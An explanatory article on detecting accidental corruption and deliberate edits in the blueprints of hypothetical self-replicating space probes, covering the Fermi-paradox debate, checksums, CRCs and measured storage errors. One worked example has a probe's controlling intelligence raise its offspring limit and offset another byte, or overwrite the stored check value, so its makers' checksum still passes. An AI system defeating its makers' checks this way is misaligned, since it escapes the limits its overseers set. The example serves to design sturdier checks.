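# Detecting Accidental Corruption and Deliberate Changes in the Blueprints of Self-Replicating Probes

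## What a replicator's blueprint is and how it can change

A self-replicating probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that flies to another star, mines an asteroid or a moon there, and builds copies of itself, which repeat the process at further stars. The idea matters to the debate about extraterrestrial intelligence because the copies multiply, so a civilization that builds the first few probes could in principle reach most of the galaxy in a short time compared with the galaxy's age. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, credits the physicist J. D. Bernal with the first proposal of a self-reproducing spacecraft. It also describes how the physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 and 1981 that intelligent extraterrestrials do not exist, because if they did, their probes would be here.

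Many writers call these craft von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described the instructions that a replicator has to carry. He never applied his theory of self-reproduction to space travel (Centauri Dreams, *Science Fiction and the Probe*, 2012). A replicator's blueprint is the stored digital instructions from which it builds its copies. Each probe gives a copy of the blueprint to every child, so a mistake in one copy can pass to all the probes descended from it. The engineering question is how a probe or its makers could detect such a mistake, and whether the same method would also detect a deliberate change.

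### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could make something as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, but a machine tool is normally more complicated than its products, which suggests that complexity must decline with each generation of machines. In lectures in the late 1940s, he proposed separating the machine that builds from the description it follows.

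Take a constructor A. If A receives a description φ(X) of some machine X, written on a tape as a string of binary marks, it gathers parts from its surroundings and builds X. Next comes a copier B, which duplicates any tape. A control unit C runs the two in order: it makes B copy the tape, makes A build from one of the copies, then attaches another copy to the finished machine and releases it. None of the three can reproduce alone. But X may be any machine, so it may be the assembly A + B + C, and then

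(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The child is a copy of the parent, including its tape. To continue reproducing, the parent must also keep a tape for itself. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, therefore describes three copies of the tape: one that A uses up during construction, one that goes to the child, and one that the parent keeps.

The same notes point out that the machine uses its description in two ways, by translating it and by copying it. A translates the description, so it has to act on what the marks mean. B only runs along the tape and reproduces each mark, which is much easier than copying a machine, whose parts connect in every direction. Copying marks without interpreting them is also why descendants inherit errors. If one mark on the tape changes before the parent reproduces, A follows the altered instruction and builds a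 child that differs from the parent at the corresponding point. B cannot distinguish a wrong mark from a right one, so it copies the altered mark too, and the child will in turn build from that tape and copy it.

The effect of a change depends on where it falls. Von Neumann added a further machine, D, which can be anything the replicator makes besides the parts it needs for reproduction. (*From Idea to Reality*, from the same history of self-reproducing machines, traces the idea of a replicator that doubles as a general-purpose factory to his work.) A random change in the working parts of A, B or C will usually stop the parent from reproducing properly. If the change is in the stretch of tape that describes A, B or C, the parent still produces a child, but the child is usually sterile. If it is in the stretch that describes D, the child reproduces normally and passes on the altered machine,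 D′, to its descendants. In a probe, D would include the engines, the instruments and many of the rules that govern what the craft does on arrival. The changes to worry about are therefore those that leave reproduction intact and alter something else.

Von Neumann had no wish to rule such changes out. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a long survey of replicator designs, stress that he was after machines that could evolve greater complexity, and that his design could withstand some mutations for that reason. A replicator meant to be safe should have a simpler architecture, they argue, which can copy itself and do little else. They also prefer a plan of the finished parts to von Neumann's own kind of tape, which listed the steps of construction in order. A change to an early step can alter everything that comes after it, and this gives evolution a wide range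 of variations to work on. (Their use of "blueprint" covers only the plan of parts; in the broad sense used here, both kinds of tape are blueprints.)

### Correcting an error and detecting one

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a bit error is a stored or copied bit with the wrong value. All protection against bit errors relies on redundancy, which means storing more than the message itself. If a probe keeps two copies of its blueprint and they disagree at some position, one of them is wrong there, but the probe can't tell which by comparing them. Von Neumann noted that a computer might similarly perform a calculation twice and stop if the results differed, so that the operator could look for the fault. With three copies, a majority vote can restore the right value of any bit that has flipped in only one of them. If the same bit has flipped in two, the vote installs the wrong value and the error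 goes unnoticed.

With two copies, a reader can therefore detect an error, and with a third can also correct it. An error-correcting code is a scheme that, like the third copy, adds enough redundancy to repair a limited number of bit errors. Practical codes need much less storage than three full copies, but if there are too many errors, any code may fail to repair them or may introduce new ones. It therefore makes sense to run a separate check after correction. The residual corruption rate, q, is the probability that a copied blueprint still contains an error when it reaches this check.

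The final check usually uses a check value, a short string of r bits computed from the blueprint. Let b be the original blueprint and f the rule for computing the check value. The makers store c = f(b). Later, a probe reads the blueprint currently in its memory, b′, and accepts it if f(b′) = c. An undetected error is a blueprint b′ that differs from b but still passes this check.

Undetected errors are always possible when the check value is shorter than the blueprint. A blueprint of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms, while a check value of r bits can take only 2ʳ, so on average 2ⁿ⁻ʳ different blueprints share each check value. For a blueprint of a million bits and a check value of 32 bits, that is 2 to the power 999,968. Almost all of these would be useless as construction plans, but they would pass the check. No choice of f can eliminate them, but the choice does affect how likely an accidental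 change is to produce one and how hard it is for somebody to find one deliberately.

The simplest rule is a checksum, a check value calculated from the data with simple arithmetic, usually addition. A computer can treat the blueprint as a list of bytes, groups of eight bits that each represent a number from 0 to 255, and add them up.

### The dispute over mutant probes

The question of whether copying errors make replicators too dangerous to build arose soon after Tipler made his case in *Physics Today* in April 1981. The magazine printed a batch of readers' replies as *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (March 1982). In one, the physicist Gregory Benford argued that no template can guarantee faithful copies and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines in flight. A probe might then change its motives, compete with its makers for the raw materials of other systems, or even return to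 destroy their biosphere. Benford thought that a society wise enough to plan for thousands of years would foresee this and keep any probes it launched within perhaps a few hundred parsecs of home.

In the same issue, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that some probes would eventually cannibalize others for materials, once the mechanism by which the machines recognised their own kind had broken down. They added that a system incapable of error would require infinite energy. Even if that is right, a builder can accept an imperfect copier as long as undetected harmful errors are rare enough, given the total number of copies the probes will ever make.

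Carl Sagan and William Newman used the danger of mutation to explain why no probes have turned up. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, summarises their 1983 paper as arguing that no wise and cautious civilization would develop replicators. A mutation might lead the machines to wipe out the home world, or to exceed any reasonable limit on their reproduction and convert all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Centauri Dreams gives much the same account, and notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a far higher rate of replication than Tipler had. If they were right, probes are absent because civilizations are too cautious to build them, and any number of civilizations may exist.

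According to Wiley, Tipler's original paper, to which Sagan and Newman were responding, had already conceded that mutation was a danger and distinguished evolved replicators from engineered ones. Evolution has no foresight, but an engineer can plan ahead and build restrictions on faulty reproduction so deeply into the machines that any mutant fails from the start. Wiley suggests that "a simple checksum might suffice" for this.

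Wiley supports the claim by comparing probe replication with computer memory and with cancer. A computer's ordinary working memory holds each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to renew every bit many times a second. Wiley says the worldwide rate of errors that escape both detection and correction is still negligible, but he gives no measurement. For cancer, he estimates that the cells of a human body divide about 100,000 times as often in a lifetime as probes would have to replicate to reach every star, yet many people never have a malignant tumour. He infers that the risk of one runaway lineage in the whole galaxy is about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, before allowing for good engineering.

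The cancer figure is a weak guide because it assumes that building a probe is no more likely to go wrong than dividing a cell, which nobody is in a position to know. The consequences also differ, since a tumour normally dies with its host, while the runaway lineage that Sagan and Newman feared has no host to die with. A civilization might reasonably refuse even a much smaller risk of such a lineage. The comparison with computer memory is more useful because it concerns the same operation that a probe performs on its blueprint, and people can measure how often that operation fails.

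Freitas and Merkle describe a checksum in the replication program that serves as an activation key. If the key is wrong, construction halts, or the system marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. They start from a standard account in which evolution requires things that multiply, pass on their characteristics, and vary in what they pass on. A replicator needs the first two, so its designer has to suppress variation to prevent evolution. In von Neumann's terms, the key makes a mutation in D as sterile as a mutation in A, B or C.

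For this to work, the check must also cover the checking routine, which is itself part of the blueprint. A flipped bit could disable the routine in the child and leave later generations with no check. A parent that checks the entire blueprint before it starts to build is as likely to catch that flip as any other.

Freitas and Merkle also think a check would have fewer viable mutants to catch than the biological comparison suggests. Organisms descend from ancestors that survived small random changes, so they often survive such changes too. A human design typically contains exact patterns that break easily, so a random error is unlikely to produce another working machine. This is plausible for the shape of a gear or the order of steps in a smelter, but much less so for a number that the machine merely looks up, such as its maximum number of offspring, because the machine will run just as well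 with a different number.

Neither the checksum nor the brittleness of the design affects defects in the machine built from the blueprint. Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that such defects could accumulate over generations until replication fails, even if the blueprint never changes.

### Accidents and deliberate changes

The dispute was about accidents. Wiley lists three ways in which a runaway lineage might begin. The first is deliberate release by a malevolent civilization, which he dismisses because neither side in the debate had it in mind. That is a fair reading of the debate, but an engineer choosing a check must also consider deliberate changes, which need not come from a hostile civilization. Wiley expects probes to be at least as intelligent as humans and able to recognise a badly abnormal offspring. A probe that understood its own design that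 well could presumably also rewrite it.

Random corruption is a change to the blueprint that nobody chose, such as bits flipped by radiation or a faulty copy. It may have a pattern, for instance when several neighbouring bits fail together, but the pattern doesn't depend on the rule f. An engineer who knows how the errors arise can therefore calculate or measure how often they will pass a given check. A deliberate modification is a change chosen by an agent, such as a saboteur or the probe's own controlling intelligence, that may know how the check works. Such an agent can discard every version that fails and install one that passes, so an error rate is of little use in predicting whether the check will catch the change. That depends on how much work it takes to find a version that does what the agent wants and has the right check value.

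Both kinds of change can affect the same line of a blueprint. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, describes Ellery's proposal to fit probes with a counter modelled on telomeres, which limit how often a cell can divide. The counter would degrade a probe's computer memory once the probe had replicated the permitted number of times. Elsewhere, the editorial gives 48 as the maximum number of offspring per probe in Ellery's scheme for colonizing the galaxy. Suppose a blueprint stores a limit of 48 offspring in a single byte, as 00110000.

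A cosmic ray flips the leftmost bit of the byte that limits how many offspring a probe builds, changing it from 00110000 (48) to 10110000 (176). The probe otherwise works normally, so without a check it would build more than three times as many offspring as its makers intended, and its descendants would inherit the new limit. If the probe uses a checksum that adds up the bytes, the total is 128 higher than expected, so the comparison fails and construction halts.

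Now suppose the probe's controlling intelligence wants more offspring and knows about the checksum. It writes 176 in the same place, then finds a byte that construction never uses and lowers it by 128. The total is unchanged, so the blueprint passes. If the intelligence can also overwrite the stored check value, it can skip the second step and replace that value with the new total.

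## How checksums and cyclic redundancy checks catch random errors

A checksum can miss accidental corruption, just as it missed the controlling intelligence's edit, because two changes can cancel each other out. Suppose a blueprint contains the bytes 48 and 200, and radiation flips the leftmost bit of each. The first byte rises by 128 to 176 and the second falls by 128 to 72. The bytes still add up to 248, so the altered blueprint passes the check.

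Such cancellations are common enough to matter. One simple checksum adds up the blueprint in blocks of r bits and keeps only the last r bits of the total. A single flip changes the total by a power of two, so the check always catches it. Two random flips land in the same column of the addition about once in r times. They then cancel if one turned a 0 into a 1 and the other a 1 into a 0, which happens half the time in random data. In the leftmost column they always cancel, because two changes of 2ʳ⁻¹ add up to either zero or 2ʳ, and the checksum ignores multiples of 2ʳ. Altogether, the checksum misses about (r + 1)/2r² of two-bit errors. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) found almost the same fraction when they simulated random flips in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

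A 32-bit checksum misses 1.6 per cent of double errors, or one in 62. That is a high rate for a check value that can take about 4.3 billion forms. Wiley's suggestion that a simple checksum might suffice is safe for isolated bit flips, but otherwise it depends on double errors being very rare.

A plain sum also stays the same if a faulty copier writes the right bytes in the wrong order. The Eclectic Light Company's *Checking data integrity* (2025) presents the Fletcher checksum as a remedy, and notes that Apple's current file system uses a 64-bit version for its metadata. A Fletcher checksum keeps two running sums. The first is the plain sum of the bytes. After adding each byte to it, the computer adds the first sum to the second, so the last byte counts once in the second sum, the byte before it twice, and so on.

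In the 16-bit version, each sum is the remainder after division by 255. For the bytes 48 and 200, the first sum is 248. The second is 48 + 248 = 296, which leaves 41. The two flips change the bytes to 176 and 72. The first sum is still 248, but the second is now 176 + 248 = 424, which leaves 169 instead of 41, so the check detects the error.

The second sum catches the error because it weights the two bytes differently. Since the sum works with remainders after division by 255, the weights repeat every 255 bytes, and two opposite flips exactly 255 bytes apart change neither sum. *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, 2023) gives 254 bytes as the longest message in which this version catches every double error. With two 16-bit sums, the weights repeat only after 65,535 blocks of 16 bits, or about a million bits.

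Koopman extended the range without lengthening the check value. His method takes up to 13 bytes at a time, divides them as one large number by 253, and adds the remainder into the two sums. In his simulations, a 16-bit check value caught every double error in messages of up to 3,276 bytes. A divisor of 255 would gain nothing from larger blocks, because a large number and the sum of its bytes leave the same remainder when divided by 255, just as a number and the sum of its decimal digits do when divided by 9. When Koopman tested a single 8-bit sum on 128-byte messages, taken eight bytes at a time, it missed 6.2 per cent of double errors with a divisor of 255 and 0.73 per cent with 253. He has no proof that 253 works for every 13-byte block, but trillions of random trials produced no exception.

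A few months later, Koopman (2023), in *An Improved Modular Addition Checksum Algorithm*, dropped the second sum. The new method in effect treats the message as one large number, divides it by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. With a 16-bit check value, it catches all single and double errors in messages of up to almost 4,000 bytes. For the 32-bit version, the software library documentation *koopman-checksum 1.0.4* (Docs.rs) lists a limit of 134 million bytes. Koopman still recommends a cyclic redundancy check for anything that lives depend on.

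### A cyclic redundancy check by hand

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is also the remainder of a division, but the division treats the data as a polynomial. Each bit is a coefficient, so 1101 stands for x³ + x² + 1. The coefficients follow the rule 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same operation, called exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. This division is easier than ordinary long division because there are no carries.

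The divisor is a fixed polynomial called the generator. Take 1011, or x³ + x + 1, as the generator and 1101 as a four-bit blueprint. The generator has degree 3, so the check value has r = 3 bits. To make room for it, append three zeros to the blueprint. Then repeatedly place the generator under the leftmost remaining 1 and apply XOR:

```
1101000
1011
-------
0110000
 1011
-------
0011100
  1011
-------
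0001010
   1011
-------
0000001
```

The remainder is 001. The makers write it in place of the three zeros and store 1101001. Because subtracting the remainder is the same as adding it, the generator divides this string exactly. A reader can therefore check the blueprint either by calculating the CRC again and comparing it with the stored one, or by dividing the whole string and checking that the remainder is zero, as the Linux kernel's *A brief CRC tutorial* points out.

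An error pattern is a string with a 1 at every position where a bit has flipped. The damaged string is the XOR of the original and the error pattern. The original leaves no remainder when divided by the generator, so the damaged string leaves the same remainder as the error pattern. The check therefore misses an error exactly when its pattern is a multiple of the generator.

The shortest such pattern is the generator itself. Flipping the bits marked in 0001011 turns 1101001 into 1100010. The reader accepts the altered blueprint, 1100, because the last three bits, 010, are the correct check value for it.

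A CRC detects or misses a given pattern of bit flips regardless of what the blueprint contains. With a sum, two flips in the same column may or may not cancel, depending on the values of the bits. Koopman and colleagues could therefore count every undetected pattern exactly for CRCs, but could only sample errors at random when they measured checksums.

Zero is also a multiple of the generator. If a memory fails and returns only 0s, the reader gets the blueprint 0000 and the check value 000, which match. Designers usually prevent this by starting the calculation from a fixed value other than zero. An all-zero string then fails the check, and a blueprint with stray zeros in front of it usually does too.

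### Errors that a CRC always catches

A flip at any one position leaves a particular remainder. For the generator 1011 the remainders are:

| Position of the flipped bit, from the right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 001 |

None of these is 000, so the CRC catches every one-bit error. When several bits flip, the remainder is the XOR of the remainders for the individual flips, and the XOR of two remainders is 000 only if they are identical. The first seven remainders are all different, so the CRC also catches every two-bit error within the seven-bit string. In a longer message, the eighth position has the same remainder as the first, so the CRC misses two flips seven places apart.

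No other generator of the same degree could delay this repetition, because three bits allow only seven nonzero remainders. In general, an r-bit CRC can catch all double errors only if the message and check value together are at most 2ʳ − 1 bits long, and for many generators the limit is lower because the remainders repeat sooner.

The Hamming distance is the smallest number of bit flips that turns one valid message, with its check value, into another. A check with Hamming distance d catches every error of fewer than d flips. For a CRC, the distance equals the smallest number of 1s in any non-zero multiple of the generator that fits into the message. The toy code has a Hamming distance of 3 at seven bits, since it catches all double errors but misses the triple error 0001011. At eight bits the multiple 10000001 also fits, and the distance drops to 2. Longer messages have room for more multiples,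 so adding length can lower the distance but never raise it.

Some generators are multiples of x + 1. All their multiples have an even number of 1s, so the CRC catches every error with an odd number of flips. But it misses about twice as many of the large errors with an even number of flips.

An r-bit CRC also catches every burst of up to r bits. A burst is a group of errors confined to a short stretch of the message. Its length is counted from the first flipped bit to the last, including both, and the bits between them may or may not have flipped. If the error pattern is shifted to the right-hand end of the string, it becomes a non-zero polynomial of degree less than r, which can't be a multiple of the generator because every non-zero multiple has degree at least r. Shifting the pattern back multiplies it by a power of x, which has no factor in common with a generator whose last bit is 1,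 so the pattern isn't a multiple of the generator anywhere in the message.

A burst of r + 1 bits goes undetected only if it matches the generator exactly, as the burst in 0001011 does. The first and last bits of a burst are always 1s, and the r − 1 bits between them can take any value, so one in 2ʳ⁻¹ bursts of that length goes undetected. For a 32-bit CRC, this is about one in two billion.

The full burst guarantee holds only if the bits enter the division in the order in which they are stored or transmitted. Koopman and colleagues cite the Firewire data link, where the bit order within each byte is the reverse of the order in the calculation, so its 32-bit CRC is guaranteed to catch bursts of only up to 25 bits. A probe that computed its CRC in the wrong bit order could lose some of its protection without any visible sign.

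### The probability of an undetected error

For errors outside these guarantees, an engineer needs a probability. Let n be the total number of stored bits, now counting the check value as well as the data. Let p be the probability that any one bit flips, and assume that the bits flip independently. Let Aᵢ be the number of error patterns with exactly i flips that pass the check. Each of those patterns has probability pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, so the total probability of an undetected error is

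P = Σ Aᵢ pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 1 to n.

In the toy code, n is 7 and the generator has 15 non-zero multiples that fit. Seven of them have three 1s, another seven have four, and one consists of seven 1s. Hence A₃ = 7, A₄ = 7, A₇ = 1 and the other terms are zero:

P = 7p³(1 − p)⁴ + 7p⁴(1 − p)³ + p⁷.

| Chance that a bit flips (p) | Chance of an undetected error (P) | Share of damaged strings that pass |
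|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000000007 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0051 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

A common rule of thumb is that an r-bit check misses a fraction 2⁻ʳ of damaged messages, which here is 0.125. The last row is close to this value. When each bit is as likely to flip as not, every pattern of 0s and 1s is equally likely, so about one in eight strings has the right check value by chance. The same would be true of any reasonable three-bit check. Koopman and colleagues observe that the choice of check hardly matters once corruption has turned the data into noise.

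The rule fails when flips are rare. In the first row, it overestimates the share of damaged strings that pass by a factor of 125,000, because nearly all of the damaged strings have one or two flips and the CRC catches all of those. For a plain checksum, the rule underestimates the share that pass. Under the rule, a 32-bit sum should miss one double error in 4.3 billion, but it misses one in 62, nearly 70 million times as many.

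An example from Koopman and colleagues shows how much the Hamming distance can matter. An imaginary autopilot control panel sends a 64-byte message 20 times a second over a line that flips one bit in 100 million. With a certain 10-bit CRC, the message and its check bits total 522 bits, the Hamming distance is 3, and 23,126 of the possible three-bit errors go undetected. The leading term of the formula is therefore 23,126 × 10⁻²⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ undetected errors per message and 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour. (Their own figure is about six times lower, apparently because they divided by the number of ordered triples of bits.) They also consider an idealised 32-bit check that misses a random 2⁻³² of all errors, including single flips, which gives about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ undetected errors per hour. That is about 50,000 times the CRC's rate, even though the idealised check uses more than three times as many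 bits.

All these calculations assume independent flips, but real errors may cluster or follow a pattern. Koopman's *32-bit CRCs might be insufficient for WiFi* (2024) discusses work by Mohit Balany and Craig Partridge, who captured 1,900 errors on a wireless network and concluded that a considerable fraction could pass the CRC that Ethernet uses.

Koopman also simulated independent flips with Murmur3, a 32-bit hash function that programmers use for quick lookups. It mixes its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. Murmur3 caught all single flips but missed about one in 4.3 billion of every other kind of error, including double flips. It did better than a plain sum but worse than the Fletcher-type and Koopman checksums, which catch every double error. Cryptographic hashes, unlike Murmur3, are designed so that nobody can feasibly find another input with the same output. They mix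 their input in a similar way and likewise aren't guaranteed to catch small numbers of flips. But a typical one has 256 bits, so it would miss about one error in 2²⁵⁶, which is negligible for any number of accidents that a probe population could suffer.

### Why a long blueprint needs many check values

Ethernet's 32-bit CRC is probably the best known. Its generator is among the better ones for very long messages because its remainders don't repeat until 2³² − 1 positions, the maximum for a 32-bit CRC. It therefore catches all double errors in messages of up to about 4.3 billion bits, or 537 million bytes. In longer messages, it misses some pairs of flipped bits.

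It guarantees much less about larger numbers of flips. Koopman and colleagues compare it with other 32-bit generators, which they identify by hexadecimal codes. The lengths below are in bits of data, without the check value:

| Generator | Catches all errors of up to 2 flips | Up to 3 flips | Up to 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82608EDB (Ethernet) | about 4.29 billion | 91,607 | 268 |
| 8F6E37A0 | 2,147,483,646 | 2,147,483,646 | 5,243 |
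| BA0DC66B | 114,663 | 114,663 | 16,360 |
| 90022004 | 65,506 | 65,506 | 32,738 |

No generator in the table is best in every column. The second catches all double errors only up to half the message length that Ethernet's does, but it also catches all triple errors up to that length, which is more than 20,000 times Ethernet's limit for triple errors. The last catches any five flips in messages of up to about four kilobytes, but guarantees almost nothing for longer ones. Engineers chose Ethernet's generator for networks on Earth, so a probe designer has no reason to copy it.

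The designer also doesn't have to rely on a published table. Koopman's *crc publication errata* (2014) corrects several lengths in his own papers, in two cases by a single bit. He distributes a program that calculates, for any generator, the greatest length at which it achieves each Hamming distance.

Suppose a blueprint has a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) and each bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping during a copy. Nobody knows how large a real blueprint would be. Copies would then have one error on average, and about 26 per cent would have two or more. A single Ethernet CRC over a blueprint this long is not guaranteed to catch multiple errors. It misses roughly one in 4.3 billion of the copies that have them, so about 6 in every 100 billion copies would have undetected errors.

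A designer can instead divide the same blueprint into blocks of 32,738 bits and give each block its own CRC with the generator 90022004. There are about 30 million blocks, and their check values add 0.1 per cent to the storage. An error can pass only if at least six bits flip in the same block. Under the same assumptions, the chance of this happening anywhere in the blueprint is below 10⁻⁴⁰. The improvement is so large because a few independent flips in a trillion bits almost never all fall in the same block. If a single fault can flip many neighbouring bits at once, the figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ no longer applies, though each block's CRC still catches any burst of up to 32 bits.

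A long message keeps some of the short-range protection even if it isn't divided into blocks. Koopman and colleagues point out that the Ethernet CRC catches any five flipped bits within a 268-bit stretch of a message of any length, as long as no other bits have flipped. A generator with a longer range in the last column of the table gives the same protection over a wider stretch.

Dividing the blueprint into blocks also creates new ways for it to go wrong. If a copier puts an intact block in the wrong place, the block still passes its own check. Koopman and colleagues suggest giving each block a sequence number that the check also covers. A CRC over the entire blueprint would be another safeguard, and they mention that some systems use both.

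If each block begins with its length, a single flipped bit in that length makes the reader look for the check value in the wrong place. The bits it finds there may happen to match, so one flipped bit can get past a CRC that would otherwise catch five. Fixed-length blocks avoid this problem, and some car networks avoid it by giving the header a separate CRC at a fixed position.

Checks can reinforce each other when they cover stretches of data of different lengths. The aircraft data standard ARINC 629 adds a parity bit to every 16-bit word, which records whether the number of 1s in the word is odd or even. It can also protect the whole message with a plain 16-bit sum. The parity bit catches any single flip in a word, so an undetected error must flip at least two bits in each word it alters. It must also alter at least two words to leave the sum unchanged. Escaping both checks therefore takes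 at least four flips, although either check alone can miss two. Koopman and colleagues found no evidence that two checks over exactly the same data raise the Hamming distance in this way, but the second check does reduce the share of larger errors that pass.

### What the checks cost to compute

Checksums became popular because they need very little computation, but this advantage over CRCs has narrowed. *Fast CRCs* (2010) describes a family of generators, chosen for speed, that let ordinary software compute a 64-bit CRC in as few as 1.5 operations per byte. In a 2023 timing comparison, Koopman found that his own checksum ran at about the same speed as Fletcher's, although the ranking varies by machine.

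A cryptographic hash takes more computation than a CRC. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, puts each 64-byte block of data through 64 rounds of mixing, or one round per byte. This takes roughly 35 additions, rotations and logical operations per byte, more than 20 times as many operations as the fast CRC. These counts are only a rough guide to running time, especially as many modern processors have special instructions for one or both.

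A slow computer performing a billion operations a second would take about three minutes to check a trillion-bit blueprint with the fast CRC and a little over an hour with SHA-256. Either time is trivial for a probe that checks its blueprint once before spending years building a child. The difference could matter on a long flight with little power, if the probe continually rereads its memory to repair single bit flips before a second one occurs.

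## What corruption looks like in real storage and copying

The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ for a blueprint divided into blocks assumes that bits flip independently, but in measurements of networks and disks, damage comes in clusters, and the same faulty part often causes it repeatedly. With some faults, the disk returns an intact block that is out of date or belongs somewhere else.

### Damage that happens between checks

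Jonathan Stone and Craig Partridge studied live Internet traffic in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (2000). Most Internet packets carry two check values. On each link between two machines, the sender adds a CRC and the receiver verifies it. The originating computer also adds the TCP checksum, a 16-bit sum that only the final recipient verifies. If damage happened only on the links, the CRCs would catch nearly all of it and the TCP checksum would hardly ever fail.

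In traces from a two-year period, between one packet in 1,100 and one in 32,000 failed the TCP checksum. Stone and Partridge collected nearly 500,000 damaged packets and compared them with the retransmitted copies. They identified nearly 100 patterns of damage and suggested causes for about half of the errors, including faulty memory and software bugs. A mailing-list discussion from the following year, *Really End-to-end or CRC vs everything else?*, sorts such errors into mixed-up buffers, transposed data, truncated buffers, missing bytes or words, and flipped bits.

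The CRCs missed the damage because it happened inside computers and routers, where no CRC covered the data. Stone (2001), in *What should e2e protocols know about lower layers?*, quotes Partridge's recollection of faulty network adapters that damaged about one packet in 100. The damage occurred after the computer had calculated the TCP checksum but before the adapter calculated the CRC, so the CRC matched the damaged data. *Ethernet Checksums Are Not Good Enough for Storage* (2015) points out that switches can cause the same problem because they recalculate the CRC before passing a packet on.

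If a parent probe calculates a new check value from its working copy of the blueprint each time it builds a child, the child receives a value that matches any damage already in that copy. The child and all its descendants will then pass the check despite the damage. To avoid this, each probe has to inherit the makers' original check value and compare its blueprint with that.

Stone and Partridge estimated that the TCP checksum misses an error in between one packet in 16 million and one in 10 billion. Levine's *The TCP and UDP checksum algorithm may soon need updating* describes users who sent their data as four-gigabyte files and found, once they began to verify file checksums, that about 20 per cent had arrived corrupted. A file of that size fills nearly three million ordinary packets, so even rare misses can corrupt a large share of files. If the damage struck packets independently, the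 network's checks missed an error in about one packet in 12 million, slightly more often than the highest rate Stone and Partridge estimated.

### Corruption on disks

Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, examined 41 months of logs from 1.53 million disks in commercial storage systems. The systems stored a checksum with every four-kilobyte block and verified it on every read. They also scanned all their disks for damage about once every two weeks. The researchers found more than 400,000 blocks that failed the checksum even though the disk had reported no error.

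About one disk in 400 (3,855 in all) had any bad blocks. The median affected disk had three, but one had 33,000, and the worst 1 per cent of affected disks had more than half of all the bad blocks. A disk of the cheaper "nearline" type had a 0.66 per cent chance of developing a bad block in its first 17 months. Once it had one, the chance of at least one more was about 60 per cent, roughly 90 times as high. On nearline disks with between two and ten bad blocks, more than half of the bad blocks were right next to another one.

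Failures on different disks were also correlated. In one storage system, 92 disks developed bad blocks, probably because they shared a faulty component. Many disks of one model, installed in unrelated systems, went bad at the same block numbers, which suggests a fault in the model's hardware or internal software. Probes built from one blueprint would have the same hardware, so a design fault could damage the same part of the blueprint in many of them. If a probe then tried to repair its blueprint by majority vote with its siblings, most of them might have the same error.

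The logs count damaged blocks, not flipped bits, so we can't tell from them how many bits flipped in a typical bad block. An engineer should assume that a damaged block may contain far more flips than the CRC is guaranteed to catch. Clustering therefore invalidates the figure of 10⁻⁴⁰, but it doesn't make a CRC a poor check. If a 32-bit CRC missed damaged blocks at random, at a rate of one in 4.3 billion, the expected number of misses among 400,000 bad blocks would be about 0.0001.

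Clustering also means fewer copies have errors than the average error rate would suggest. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises a six-month test at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 2007. CERN wrote about 97 petabytes across 3,000 machines and found 128 megabytes of permanently corrupted data and 500 errors. At that rate, a 125-gigabyte blueprint would contain about 1,300 corrupted bits on average. If these occurred independently, practically every copy would have some. But if the 500 errors account for all of the damage, each one corrupted about a quarter of a megabyte, and only one copy in about 1,500 would have an error. On hardware like CERN's, the residual corruption rate q for a blueprint of this size would then be about 0.0006.

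Copying still occasionally corrupts files. A radio telescope in Australia used archiving software that sent files to long-term storage without reading them back to verify their checksums. According to *The Murchison Widefield Array Phase III upgrade* (2026), this led to some very rare corruption. Servers installed in June 2025 verify each file's checksum at the destination and send the file again if the check fails. A parent probe could do the same by reading the blueprint back from its child's memory before releasing the child.

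Small samples often contain no corruption. For *Public Battery Field Data* (2026), researchers downloaded 5,935 files with published digests or checksums and checked another 109 files inside archives. All of them matched. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that result is still compatible with a corruption rate of up to about one file in 2,000. *2025 Optical Media Durability Update* (2025) reports that all 45 discs in an annual test passed again, but a sample that small is compatible with a much higher rate.

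Without a check, a machine reading corrupted data may have no sign that anything is wrong. *Themis* (2026) describes a test that flipped one bit of a file on ext2, an older Linux file system that has no checksums for file contents. The computer returned the altered file and reported a successful read. Flipping one bit in the marker that identifies the file system made the whole file system inaccessible. The two outcomes differ much as a mutation in von Neumann's D differs from one in A, B or C.

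### When a damaged blueprint contains valid blocks

Willison (2025) quotes the designer of Dropbox's storage system as saying that competent providers lose data through bugs and operator error, not disk failures. Such faults can damage a file and still leave every CRC in it valid. The table shows how well a CRC stored with each block detects several kinds of fault.

| Fault | Does the block's own CRC catch it? | What else can catch it |
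|---|---|---|
| The disk stops partway through a write, leaving part new data and part old | Almost always | A check over the whole blueprint |
| A complete block, with its CRC, lands in the wrong place | No | A position number that the CRC covers |
| The disk never writes a new block, so the old one remains | No | A check value stored elsewhere |
| The blueprint ends early, after a complete block | No | The expected length, or a check over the whole blueprint |
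| The same bits flip in word after word | Usually, but if the pattern is a multiple of the generator, never | A different kind of check |
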